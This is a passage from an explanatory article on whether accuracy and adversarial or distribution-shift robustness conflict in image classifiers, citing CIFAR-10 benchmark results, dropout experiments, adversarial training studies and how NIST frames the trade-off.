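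The proof is a good reply to the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict for these images, but it doesn't provide a usable classifier. It relies on the distance to every possible image of a class, including images of dogs that nobody has photographed, while a developer has only a sample. The measurements also come from samples, and the researchers excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images with conflicting labels. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) adds that even when a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, it may be impossible to learn one that is both.

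Yang and colleagues think the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes mainly from existing training methods. Their robust models did much better on training images than on new ones, so they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. For one method on the SVHN dataset, ordinary accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. Both could not have improved if the model had already reached a limit where gaining one meant losing the other.

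### The gap since 2018

The best published results have also improved on both measures. These are for CIFAR-10 with the standard limit of 8/255:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training, 2018** | 92.20% | 0.00% |
| **Adversarial training, 2018** | 79.57% | 41.93% |
| **RobustBench's most robust model** | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The 2018 figures come from Tsipras and colleagues, who used a weaker attack than RobustBench does, so the improvement in robustness is probably larger than these figures show. The newer model is also slightly more accurate than Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary model. It still loses about 18 points of accuracy under attack, although a test with people by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that some altered images no longer have a clear correct answer.

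Training for robustness can still lower ordinary accuracy. The newer model benefits from years of other improvements, so a fair comparison requires models that differ only in whether their training targeted robustness. Tsipras and colleagues made that comparison and found that adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. The effect depends on the task and the attack limit. On MNIST with a limit of 0.1, the adversarially trained model had 99.36% ordinary accuracy, against 99.31% for the ordinary one.

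With few training examples, adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy because it stops the model from relying on accidental patterns. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a review of trade-offs between ethical principles, reports that adversarial training tends to lower accuracy instead as datasets grow. It also reports that accuracy and robustness tend to go together when robustness means tolerating wrong labels in the training data. Design choices can also favour one property over the other. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which batch normalisation, a common way to stabilise training, made models more accurate but some of them easier to attack.

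### Which changes put the two in tension

| Type of change | What higher ordinary accuracy suggests |
|---|---|
| **New images collected in a similar way** | Higher accuracy on the new images, often very predictably |
| **Noise, blur and other corruptions** | Often higher accuracy, but the strength of the link depends on the corruption |
| **A new hospital or camera** | Sometimes higher accuracy, sometimes nothing, and occasionally lower accuracy |
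| **Cases where a shortcut fails** | Possibly lower accuracy, which an average can hide |
| **Deliberate attack** | Very little, unless the developers trained the models to resist attacks |

Accuracy on the original data is reasonable evidence of robustness to a shift only if earlier tests have established a linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy under that same shift, and the new model resembles the models tested. The result is still an estimate of average accuracy, so it wouldn't reveal a group of patients for whom the model does worse.

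NIST is therefore correct that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension", but they are not always. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) overstates the conflict by calling a trade-off typical and saying that a system can rarely score high on both. That description fits many results on attacks, but not the thousands of models on Miller and colleagues' lines, where accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on the original data.

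The answer can also depend on whether robustness means performing well after a change or losing little performance. In the calculation with s = 0.7, raising ordinary accuracy from 80% to 90% raises accuracy after the shift from 72.2% to 81.5%, but it also increases the drop from 7.8 points to 8.5. Since NIST defines robustness in terms of maintaining performance, an organisation could report this as a tension between accuracy and robustness, even though the more accurate system makes fewer mistakes both before and after the shift.
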